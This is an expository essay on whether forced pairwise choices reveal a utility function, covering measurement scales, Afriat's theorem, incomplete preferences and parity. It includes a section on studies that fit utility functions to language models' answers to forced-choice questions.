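# Whether forced choices reveal a utility function when the comparisons are meaningless

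## What a choice between two options can measure

A forced choice is a question that offers two options and requires the respondent to pick one. Economists and psychologists have long used such questions to find out what people value, and some researchers now put them to language models. Researchers usually ask about many pairs and then fit a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. But a respondent who must choose will give an answer even if the question has no clear meaning, they had no view on it, or they do not rank the two options. Researchers disagree about what the answers show in those cases, and about what the fitted numbers mean.

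Suppose a county council has money for one project and asks residents whether to restore a wetland or repair a cathedral. The form has two boxes and nowhere to write "neither" or "I can't say". If a resident ticks the wetland, we would naturally infer that she prefers it, and for many residents we would be right. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent things that are not numbers, deals with what must be true of her for that inference to be correct and how much more we could conclude from her tick.

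### From preferences to numbers

Economists describe a person's preferences with a preference relation, which is the set of all pairs (A, B) where the person considers A at least as good as B. If she considers A at least as good as B but not the reverse, she prefers A. If she considers each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. She then ranks them as exactly equal, so a small improvement to either one would decide the choice. Completeness is the assumption that, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity is the assumption that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

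A utility function u represents a person's preferences when u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. Some preferences have no such function. If someone prefers a wetland to a cathedral, the cathedral to a footbridge, and the footbridge to the wetland, then u(wetland) would have to be greater than itself.

A representation theorem gives conditions under which a utility function exists. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) prove a simple one in *Basic Measurement Theory*. They assume that for any two options exactly one of three things holds (a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or is indifferent), that preference is transitive, and that indifference sorts the options into groups of equals. A utility function then exists if there are no more groups than there are whole numbers.

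Their proof constructs a utility function by taking the options in any order and giving the first one 0. The nth option gets n if it beats every earlier option, −n if it loses to all of them, and a fraction between their numbers if it falls between two of them. Suppose the resident ranks the wetland first, the footbridge second and the cathedral last. A researcher who takes them in the order wetland, cathedral, footbridge will give the wetland 0, the cathedral −2 and the footbridge perhaps −½. Another who takes them in the order footbridge, cathedral, wetland will give the footbridge 0, the cathedral −2 and the wetland 3. Both sets of numbers represent her preferences correctly, but the footbridge is closer to the wetland in the first and closer to the cathedral in the second. That difference comes from the order in which the researchers took the options, not from the resident's preferences.

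Larger sets of options need a further condition, which preferences can fail to meet. Suppose a resident compares plans by hectares of wetland, and looks at metres of cathedral roof only when the hectares are equal. Her preferences are complete and transitive, yet no utility function represents them if both amounts can vary continuously. Suppes and Zinnes cite this kind of ordering as the classical counterexample and leave the proof to the reader. The usual argument is that each number of hectares would need its own interval of utility values to cover the different amounts of roof. The intervals could not overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible numbers of hectares than fractions.

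The theorem assumes that the respondent satisfies the axioms, so this has to be checked. Answers to a forced-choice survey can't be used to check completeness, because the form requires a choice for every pair whatever the respondent thinks. In the experiment that Suppes and Zinnes have in mind, people lift weights in pairs and may report that two of them seem equally heavy. The council's form doesn't offer that option, so it would record a tie as a preference.

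The theorem also requires ties to be transitive, but people's ties may not be. A listener may judge tone a just as loud as tone b, and b just as loud as c, yet find a definitely louder than c. Similarly, a resident might not care about one reed bed more or less but care a good deal about fifty. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce devised a weaker structure, the semiorder, for judgments like these, and other theorists have built representations for people who leave some pairs unranked.

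### How much the numbers carry

If many different sets of numbers fit a respondent's choices equally well, only what those sets have in common can tell us about the respondent. The psychologist Stevens (1946) used this idea to classify scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and had failed to agree. Stevens proposed asking instead which transformations of the numbers would preserve a scale's information. Three of his scale types matter for utility.

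| Scale | Permitted changes | Physical example | What the numbers convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Which option ranks higher |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius | Also how the gaps between options compare |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a positive | Mass, length | Also how many times one value is another |

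Choices between sure options, taken one at a time, give an ordinal scale. Suppes and Zinnes prove that any two numberings of the same ranking are related by a monotone transformation, and in general by nothing stronger. (They include order-reversing transformations. Stevens excludes them, which fits utility functions because, by convention, better options get higher numbers.) Researchers who observe many choices on each pair can also use how often each option wins. They do this with random utility models, which represent an option's utility as an average plus noise.

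How a scale looks is a poor guide to its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equal increments of opinion. Similarly, Suppes and Zinnes note that an engineer can fix two points on a dial and divide the space between them into equal parts, but if the underlying measurement gives only an order, so will the readings. A utility reported as 7.31 may likewise give only an order. Narens (1981) notes that treating a variable as having an interval or ratio scale already involves an empirical assumption about it.

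John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supported the stronger assumption by letting people choose between gambles. The resident might choose between the footbridge for certain and a lottery that gives her the wetland with probability p and the cathedral otherwise. At p = 1 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0 she takes the footbridge. If she switches at p = 0.7, we can set u(wetland) = 1, u(cathedral) = 0 and u(footbridge) = 0.7. The method needs continuity and independence as well as completeness and transitivity. Continuity guarantees that such a switching point exists, and independence means that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a choice does not change the preference. If all four axioms hold, she will choose among lotteries as if she were maximizing the expected value of u. Only the zero and the unit of u remain arbitrary, so u is an interval scale, and it is meaningful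 to say that the step from cathedral to footbridge (0.7) is larger than the step from footbridge to wetland (0.3).

Unusually, this theory starts with preferences over lotteries, and the theorist deduces preferences over outcomes from them, as the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern* explains. Completeness therefore has to hold for every gamble as well as every project. A resident who struggled to rank the wetland and the cathedral won't find it easier to answer a question about a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of the other.

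Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that a researcher can sometimes measure more than order without using gambles, by constructing additive scales for two attributes from only the ranking of their combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person's preference for a reward, which depends on both its size and the delay before it arrives. This method also requires the rankings to satisfy specific conditions, which researchers have to test.

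### Is the wetland worth twice the cathedral?

In measurement theory, Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible change of scale. In their example, the maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius, the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. So "today's temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's" is meaningless unless the speaker names the scale. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

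Suppose a researcher reports u(wetland) = 10 and u(cathedral) = 5, and a newspaper writes that residents value the wetland twice as much. If the scale is ordinal, the researcher may square both numbers, which makes the wetland worth four times the cathedral. If the scale is interval, the researcher may add 10 to both, which makes the wetland worth only a third more. The factor of two stays the same only on a ratio scale, where the researcher may multiply both numbers by a positive constant but not add to them. The claim that residents prefer the wetland holds on all three scales. Stevens likewise concludes that it is meaningless to call one value twice another on any interval scale.

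A researcher could instead make a related claim that is meaningful. "Restoring the wetland improves on doing nothing by twice as much as repairing the cathedral does" compares two differences, so it is meaningful on an interval scale, provided the researcher also asked about doing nothing. The researcher could also ask whether a resident would give up one wetland for two cathedrals, which the resident can answer by choosing between amounts of things, without anyone dividing one utility by another. And if 600 residents tick the wetland and 300 tick the cathedral, the researcher could report that twice as many chose the wetland. This ratio is meaningful because counts allow no change of scale, but it doesn't measure how much more the wetland is worth.

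Adding utilities across residents has the same problem. Suppose Ana's utilities are 1 for the wetland and 0 for the cathedral, and Ben's are the reverse. The two options then have equal totals. But each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, so we can multiply Ben's numbers by three and leave Ana's alone, which gives the cathedral the higher total. Choices alone, even between lotteries, do not establish a common unit.

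Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that one could well regard invariance as necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. In *Theories of Meaningfulness*, Narens treats a claim as meaningful for a branch of science if it belongs to that branch's subject matter. The theory's standing is still in dispute, and Rizza (2025) argues that philosophers do not yet adequately understand it. The newspaper's claim fails the invariance test, so it is not meaningful whether invariance is only necessary or also sufficient.

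### When the comparison itself is meaningless

The invariance test applies to statements about numbers somebody already has, so it can't detect a comparison that went wrong earlier, when the resident read the question. Suppose a resident flips a coin and ticks the wetland, and a researcher gives the wetland 1 and the cathedral 0. "The wetland has the higher utility" stays true under every increasing transformation, so it is meaningful in the measurement-theoretic sense, but it is worthless as a description of the resident. Luce and Suppes remark in *Representational Measurement Theory* that numerical representations seem possible for variables where people have a clear sense of "greater than". A resident can lack that sense in at least three ways.

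The council's question may have no clear content. "Restore a wetland" could mean replanting two hectares of reeds or buying out the farms on a flood plain, and "repair a cathedral" could mean fixing a gutter or rebuilding a spire. Two residents who both tick the wetland may have different projects in mind. Suppes and Zinnes say that "Stendhal weighed 150" has no clear empirical meaning until someone names the scale. The council's question has a similar gap, because measurement in their framework starts from a set of identifiable entities and the council has not identified the projects.

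Suppose the council fixes this with a new form that describes forty hectares of a particular marsh and the north roof of a particular cathedral, at the same cost and over the same five years. The question is now clear, but it may reach a resident who has never heard of the marsh or been inside the cathedral. He ticks the marsh because he saw a heron that morning, or because it was the first box. Both options exist and he understands them, but he had no preference between them before the form arrived. He may well have one afterwards and defend it.

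The last case is harder to fix with better information. A retired ornithologist has counted birds on the marsh for thirty years and sings in the cathedral choir. She fully understands the question and has often thought about it, but she neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good. If she did consider them equal, adding a hectare of marsh would make her prefer the wetland, and it doesn't. She ticks the wetland because the form requires an answer. The options are incomparable for her, so her preferences violate the completeness axiom.

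The council cannot use its records to tell these residents apart, or to distinguish them from a fourth who likes wetlands better. One response is that there is no further difference to find. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to apply it, a view known as operationalism. On that view, a preference could be just whatever the form elicits, and the form could never be wrong about anyone. Critics of operationalism count this automatic reliability among its faults, and a realist about measurement would say that the ornithologist's attitude to the marsh does not depend on whether she has filled in a form.

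## The view that consistent choices are enough

Many economists would accept a version of Bridgman's position. If a resident's choices are consistent enough for a utility function to fit them, they would say that she has the preferences the function describes, and that no further fact about her mind is needed. On this view, the ornithologist's preferences consist of the choices she ticks, even though she may feel that she can't rank the marsh and the cathedral.

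### Afriat's theorem

Paul Samuelson started this programme in 1938 with *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists at the time explained purchases by the utility people got from goods, which nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted to build the theory of demand from the purchases themselves. He assumed that if a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she will not buy the second bundle when she can afford the first. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and anyone with the prices and receipts can check it.

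The weak axiom rules out a direct reversal between two bundles but not a longer cycle. Sydney Afriat dealt with cycles of any length in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967), using a finite list of purchases, which is all a researcher ever has. At entry t on the list, the prices are pₜ (all positive) and the shopper buys bundle xₜ for pₜ·xₜ. She reveals a preference for xₜ over every bundle that would have cost no more at those prices, and over any bundle that a chain of such comparisons leads to. Her purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if, whenever she reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, xₜ would have cost at least as much as xₛ at prices pₛ.

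In the modern form, which owes much to the economist Hal Varian, Afriat's theorem is that four conditions are equivalent:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function rationalises the purchases. That is, each bundle she bought has at least as much utility as every bundle that would have cost no more.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers Uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of entries s and t.
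4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases.

"Locally nonsatiated" means that every bundle has a better one close by. The theorem needs this condition because a function that gives every bundle the same number would otherwise rationalise any purchases.

Suppose the council gives a resident 10 tokens to divide between hectares of marsh and metres of cathedral roof. On the first form, a hectare costs 1 token and a metre costs 2, and she picks 2 hectares and 4 metres. On the second form, the prices are swapped, and she picks 4 hectares and 2 metres. Each time, she could have had the bundle she picked on the other form for only 8 tokens, so no utility function of the required kind fits her choices.

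If she picks 2 hectares and 6 metres on the second form instead, her choices pass, because that bundle would have cost 14 tokens on the first form and she couldn't have chosen it there. We can set both λs to 1, U₁ to 0 and U₂ to 3. The third condition then gives a utility function whose value for h hectares and r metres is the smaller of h + 2r − 10 and 2h + r − 7. Any value of U₂ from 2 to 4 would also work.

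The council's original form has no prices, so a simpler test applies. For a finite set of choices between pairs, some utility function gives every chosen option a higher number than the rejected one if and only if no chain of choices leads back to its start.

In both cases the function ranks more than the resident did. It assigns every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared, so its ranking is complete, including pairs she never saw and pairs she couldn't rank. A researcher who finds that a utility function fits her choices therefore learns nothing about whether her preferences are complete.

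### Preference as a pattern of choice

Amartya Sen doubted that choices alone could reveal preferences. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he recalled Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide between them. If the donkey had eaten from one, an economist would have recorded that it considered that haystack at least as good as the other, which is the judgment it was unable to make. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen described a guest who declines the last apple but would take one if there were two. She chooses nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which looks inconsistent until we learn that she is being polite. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as what the person is trying to do.

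The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that preferences, which he takes to be overall comparative evaluations, produce choices only in combination with beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, so it would be a mistake to infer that he prefers death to a life with her.

Johanna Thoma replies to this criticism in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepts that economists need some facts about a person's mind to describe the options, but argues that the preference itself can still be a pattern in behaviour. We can then describe Romeo as choosing between death and a life without Juliet, since those were the options as he saw them. We can also treat "take the last apple" and "take one of two apples" as different options, which removes the guest's inconsistency. This definition lets economists apply one theory to households, firms and other agents that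 work very differently inside. It is also appealing for language models, since researchers disagree about whether these have mental states.

Redescribing the options helps less with the donkey, because no new description of the haystacks gives the donkey a ranking. A strict behaviourist can answer that if the donkey always goes left, it prefers the left haystack, because its preference is nothing more than that pattern of choice. This position is coherent, but it means that a lack of ranking can only appear as some pattern of choice, and forced choices allow few patterns.

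### Five hundred outcomes and 23 language models

The most prominent recent application of this approach is to language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated whether these models have values or merely repeat opinions from their training data. The team, based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the trivial ("You receive a kayak") to the catastrophic, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They presented pairs of these outcomes to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models.

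Each question began, "The following two options describe observations about the state of the world ..." The two outcomes followed, labeled "Option A" and "Option B", and the last line was "Please respond with only 'A' or 'B'."

If the wetland were always listed before the cathedral and the cathedral before the footbridge, a model that always answered A would look perfectly consistent. The team therefore asked each question ten times in each order and used the share of the 20 answers that went to each outcome. They drew the answers independently, which helps their case because a model with no record of its earlier answers can't stay consistent by remembering them, as a resident filling in a questionnaire might.

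In the later conference version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues report that they used 8,965 pairs to fit each model's utilities, about 7% of the 124,750 possible pairs. They chose these in rounds, favouring pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few questions so far. They then fitted a random utility model of a kind that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

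P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the wetland has an average of 1, the cathedral has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 1, the model predicts that the respondent will choose the wetland 76% of the time. Lowering both variances to 0.25 raises this to 92%. If the averages are equal, the prediction is 50% whatever the variances are.

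A model with 1,000 adjustable numbers might fit the answers it was built from without telling us much, so the team tested it on pairs they had held out. For each of these pairs, they checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the outcome that the language model chose more often. The conference version compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a simulated respondent that answers at random:

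| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Probability of a cycle among three outcomes | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular outcome. Random answers average above 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues give the cycle probabilities as logarithms, and the percentages here assume base 10, as on their chart's axis. They write that the probability fell below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o's probability evidently stayed above 1%, but its answers were still far from random. Across all the models, accuracy on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

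Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. They asked about gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, fitted a utility to each gamble, and measured how far it was from the expected utility of the outcomes. They found that the gap shrank as MMLU scores rose, even for gambles where the model had to supply the probabilities, such as the result of the 2028 US presidential election.

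In another experiment, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple statistical readouts of a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility when the model was given that outcome alone. In small models the probes did little better than chance, but in larger ones they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. This is good evidence that, at least in the larger models, the choices draw on information about each outcome that is already present in the model. Strict behaviourists can make little use of this evidence, though, because they define preference without reference to what happens inside the respondent.

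The fitted utilities also remained highly correlated when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced A and B with other labels, or placed the questions in long software engineering logs. However, the team reports these checks only for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

From results like these, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have "meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense". In that sense, an agent has values if a utility function describes its preferences. They acknowledge that a model which believes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to news of a cure, which is Hausman's point about beliefs again, but they found little distortion from this in practice. Critics suspect more, particularly in the questions about saving people from terminal illness, where a model may have understood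 the options differently from the researchers. Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between human lives, which requires the utilities to measure more than the order of preferences.

### Recording indifference

A model may have no preference between a kayak and a cloud storage account, but a forced-choice question requires it to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the procedure records such a model as indifferent. If the model picks at random, each outcome gets about half of the answers. If it always says "A", each outcome still gets half, because each one is option A in half of the questions. The random utility model then gives the two outcomes equal or nearly equal average utilities.

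The second habit is common. The team looked at pairs on which a model's confidence was below 70%, and found that GPT-4o tended to answer A in both orders while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a strategy models have learned to express indifference in a forced choice. In their main example, GPT-4o chooses between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and answers A whichever option comes first. GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the team raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. So the model can take the options into account, and its habit of answering A appears only when they are close.

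They also compared utilities fitted with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging improved predictions for held-out pairs across a wide range of models. They take this as strong evidence that order effects represent indifference.

This reply answers the simplest form of the objection, because an indifferent respondent who answers at random or always ticks the first box doesn't distort the fitted ranking. But the evidence doesn't show that the respondents recorded as indifferent really are. Averaging would improve the fit whenever a habit of choosing by position is unrelated to the outcomes, and a respondent could have that habit because it was indifferent, couldn't rank the options, or hadn't understood them.

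A simple bias toward one position would also explain the car example. Suppose GPT-4o has a constant bias toward answering A and slightly prefers the car to $3,000. If the bias is stronger than the preference, the model will answer A in both orders, and averaging will turn a real preference into a tie. At $10,000 or $1,000, the difference in value is large enough to outweigh the bias.

Some newer evidence fits this explanation. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose from menus of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. Moving an investment to another place on the menu could change the value that a model attached to it. They count this as a failure of consistency, not a way of expressing indifference. They add that the instability visibly affects choices only near indifference, where a small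 shift is enough to change the answer, so we should expect an "always A" pattern among close options on either account.

The car example also tests sums that are far apart. If GPT-4o ranks $3,000 and the car as exactly equal, $3,100 should be enough to make it choose the money. If it still answers A at $3,100, $3,500 and $4,000, it can't be indifferent between the car and each of those sums unless it is also indifferent between the sums themselves. The change in its answer at $10,000 doesn't show whether it would switch at $3,100 or keep answering A.

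### Completeness without an opt-out

Mazeika and colleagues use the standard definition of completeness and note that an agent might not decide on every pair, which would leave what they call "preferential gaps". Their question has no option for reporting a gap, so they use decisiveness as a proxy and interpret higher average confidence as a sign of more complete preferences. Average confidence had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU scores. Mazeika and colleagues caution that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or "merely random arrangements".

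Confidence is an imperfect proxy for complete preferences. A resident who is exactly indifferent between many pairs of projects has complete preferences, but her confidence will be low. The ornithologist has incomplete preferences, but her confidence will be 100% if she ticks the wetland every time just to get through the form. The random utility model can't correct for this because it always treats one option as better or the two as equal, whatever averages and variances it assigns them.

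Buchanan and Foster use a different definition, which depends on how a language model produces an answer. The model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is a random utility model, with the logits as average utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. The proof applies to any logits, including those of a model that answers nonsensically, so being able to represent the answers to one question this way is not evidence of a preference. They therefore treat the axioms of rational choice as further restrictions and test them across many menus.

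They call a model complete on a menu if its answer is certain to be one of the options listed, and their completeness index is the total probability that the model gives to those options. If a model puts 50% on A and 50% on B, it scores 1. If it puts 80% on A, 10% on B and 10% on the opening word of "I can't compare these", it scores 0.9. A model therefore lowers its score by honestly reporting that it can't compare the options, but not by choosing between them at random. They acknowledge that the traditional axiom concerns whether an agent can rank the options, and present staying on the menu as a way to put that requirement into practice. They also point out that masking every logit outside the menu, which removes all other answers, makes any model satisfy their condition exactly.

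Other parts of their study support the behavioural view more directly. The models almost always respected dominance (they preferred a higher return at the same risk) and ranked the investments transitively. All twelve were risk-averse, though to different degrees. But adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't.

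For some purposes, a stable order of choice is enough. Buchanan and Foster are concerned with people who let a model make financial decisions for them. These clients want to know which portfolio the model will pick, and whether its choices form a cycle that a trader could exploit by repeatedly selling it the same assets at a profit. If the model picks the safer portfolio every time, the client can plan around that without asking whether the model really ranks the two. A stable order is also enough for a council that wants to predict how residents will fill in next year's form.

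Supporters of the view have difficulty moving from predicting choices to describing what a respondent values. They can defend transitivity with data, because a respondent could have chosen in cycles and mostly didn't. They can also defend stability with data, by rewording the questions and asking again. They have no comparable evidence for completeness, because a form with two boxes can't test it. To claim that the ornithologist considers the wetland better than the cathedral, or exactly as good, they have to assume that she ranks the two, which is the point in dispute.

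## The view that some options have no ranking

Some theorists drop that assumption. On their view, the ornithologist doesn't rank the marsh against the cathedral. They think she is neither confused nor hiding a preference, and that a theory of preference should be able to describe her. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable. The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a theory that allows for such people in *Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?"

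Aumann kept versions of the other axioms and proved that a utility function u still exists. If a person prefers A to B, then u(A) is greater than u(B), but u(A) may also be greater than u(B) when the person doesn't rank A and B. A researcher who takes higher utility to show a preference will therefore attribute preferences to people who don't have them.

### One person, several utility functions

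We can avoid this problem by using a set of utility functions instead of one. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok considered preferences over lotteries that satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity but may be incomplete. They proved that for any such preferences there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

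where E[u(p)] is the expected utility of lottery p. If U contains only one function, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. If it contains several, and some give p the higher expected utility while others give it to q, the person doesn't rank p and q.

Suppose the ornithologist judges projects by two criteria, birds and music. Her birdwatching function u₁ gives 2 points for each hectare of marsh and 1 for each metre of cathedral roof. Her singing function u₂ gives 1 point for each hectare and 2 for each metre.

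| Project | u₁ (birds) | u₂ (music) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hectares of marsh | 80 | 40 |
| 41 hectares of marsh | 82 | 41 |
| 40 metres of roof | 40 | 80 |
| 25 hectares and 25 metres | 75 | 75 |
| Coin toss between 40 hectares and 40 metres | 60 | 60 |

She prefers 41 hectares to 40, because both functions give the larger marsh more points, but she doesn't rank either marsh against the roof. The marsh scores higher than the roof above 20 hectares on u₁, but only above 80 hectares on u₂. She therefore prefers the roof to a marsh of less than 20 hectares, prefers a marsh of more than 80 hectares to the roof, and doesn't rank the two when the marsh is between those sizes. A single utility function of this kind would give one exchange rate between hectares and metres, but she has a range of rates, from half a hectare per metre to two.

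She prefers the combined project in the table to a coin toss between the marsh and the roof, but she doesn't rank it against either of them. No single utility function can represent these preferences. With one function, the expected utility of the toss would be halfway between the utilities of the marsh and the roof, so anything better than the toss would also have to be better than at least one of them.

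Preferences can also be incomplete because of beliefs. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a model in which a person has one utility function but a set of probabilities, and ranks one option above another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. A resident may know exactly how much she values bitterns and still be unable to rank the marsh, because she can't say how likely they are to return.

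Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a reason to expect one person to have several rankings. They study how people want automated decision rules, such as one for allocating kidneys, to behave. In their model, a person has several priorities, each of which is a complete and transitive ranking of the possible rules. The model distinguishes conflict from indifference, whereas a forced choice records a single pick in both cases. A person is conflicted if a runaway trolley will hit either their mother or a thousand strangers, because strong priorities support opposite answers. They are indifferent if it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, because no priority supports either answer.

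Flanigan and Si also identify a difficulty separate from indecision. A resident may want the council to spread its money fairly across the county. Her answer about the marsh then depends on what else the council funds, which a question about one pair of projects leaves out. They show that a standard class of random utility models is the special case of their model in which both difficulties disappear. In that case, a person's priorities reduce to a single difference in score between the options, and any indecision is just noise around that difference.

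### The small improvement test

A resident who can't choose between the marsh and the roof might still be indifferent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz gave a way to distinguish equal options from options with no ranking. Suppose neither of two options is better than the other. If they are equal, anything better than one must also be better than the other. So if a third option is better than only one of them, they aren't equal.

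For the ornithologist in our example, a 41-hectare marsh is better than a 40-hectare one but not better than the roof, so the 40-hectare marsh and the roof can't be equal. A researcher who runs this test should also ask her to compare the two marshes directly. If she doesn't care about the extra hectare or hasn't noticed it, the smaller marsh and the roof could still be equal for her.

The test rules out a tie, but philosophers disagree about how the two options do compare. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Others think that one option may be better without the person knowing it, or that "better" may be too vague to settle the case. More time or information should help if the difficulty is ignorance, but it may not help someone whose criteria conflict,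 because they may already know everything relevant.

Caspar Hare describes a puzzle about such cases in *Take the Sugar* (2010). In our terms, the council tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes contains the marsh and which contains the roof. It then adds one hectare of marsh to the right-hand envelope. The ornithologist doesn't know how the coin landed. The right-hand envelope has an expected value of 62 on u₁ and 61 on u₂, while the left has 60 on both, so she prefers the right. Yet she knows that she would have no preference between the contents if she could see them. Hare favours taking the envelope with the extra hectare. If he is right, a person can give a firm and reasonable answer about uncertain prospects without ranking their possible outcomes.

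Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok adapted the test to choice data in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006). They assume that we can observe every option a person would be willing to take from each menu. If two options are equal for her and she would take one of them from a menu, she would also take the other if it replaced the first. The ornithologist would take either the roof or the 41-hectare marsh when offered those two. If we replace the roof with the 40-hectare marsh, she will take only the larger marsh, so the roof and the 40-hectare marsh aren't equal for her.

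This pattern violates the usual consistency axiom for such data, so Eliaz and Ok use a weaker one. It requires that if an option on a menu has proved no worse than each option a person would take from that menu, she should be willing to take it too. Neither axiom works as a test on the council's original form, because if the ornithologist ticks first the 40-hectare marsh and then the 41-hectare marsh over the roof, her answers look like an ordinary preference for marshes.

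*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer that was similar to the small improvement test. People could commit to a lottery or a sum of cash, or wait a week to choose between them. Committing to either one added a small bonus to its payout. Someone indifferent between the two should commit and take the bonus, so Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted a preference for waiting as a sign of incompleteness. However, someone who expected to learn something useful during the week would also have a reason to wait.

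### Consistent answers from an incomplete ranking

The previous view relied on consistency, but someone with an incomplete ranking can answer a forced-choice survey with perfect consistency. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. He proved that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one without reversing anything already in it. (The theorem is about strict rankings, so we treat options that are exactly equal as one.)

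The proof starts with two options, A and B, that the person doesn't rank, and puts A above B. By transitivity, A and everything above it must then rank above B and everything below it. This could create a cycle only if B already ranked above A, and we assumed the two had no ranking. We then repeat this with another unranked pair. The process ends in a complete ranking if there are finitely many options. With infinitely many, the proof needs the axiom of choice, and there may be no utility function that represents the resulting ranking.

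The proof works just as well with B above A. Suppose the council asks the ornithologist about 40 and 41 hectares of marsh and 40 and 41 metres of roof. She prefers 41 hectares to 40 and 41 metres to 40, but doesn't rank either marsh against either roof. Six complete rankings are consistent with those two preferences, including one that puts both marshes above both roofs and one that does the reverse. She can answer from either of these without contradicting herself, and a researcher can fit a utility function to her answers.

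She would need a rule for choosing among the six rankings. She could answer every question as a birdwatcher, which puts both marshes on top, or favour whichever project is nearer her house. If she settles each pair separately, she may contradict herself. She might tick the 40-hectare marsh over the 40-metre roof, and later that roof over the 41-hectare marsh. Since she also prefers 41 hectares to 40, her answers would form a cycle.

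Consistent answers are evidence that a respondent follows a stable rule, but that rule may also decide between options when the respondent has no preference. The answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected could come from a model that ranks most pairs, or from one that ranks some pairs and uses a consistent rule to answer the rest.

### Letting people decline to choose

The obvious way to look for incomplete preferences is to let people decline to choose, but it is hard to get them to do so honestly. If the experimenter picks at random whenever someone says "I don't know", a person who likes gambling has a reason to say it even when they have a preference.

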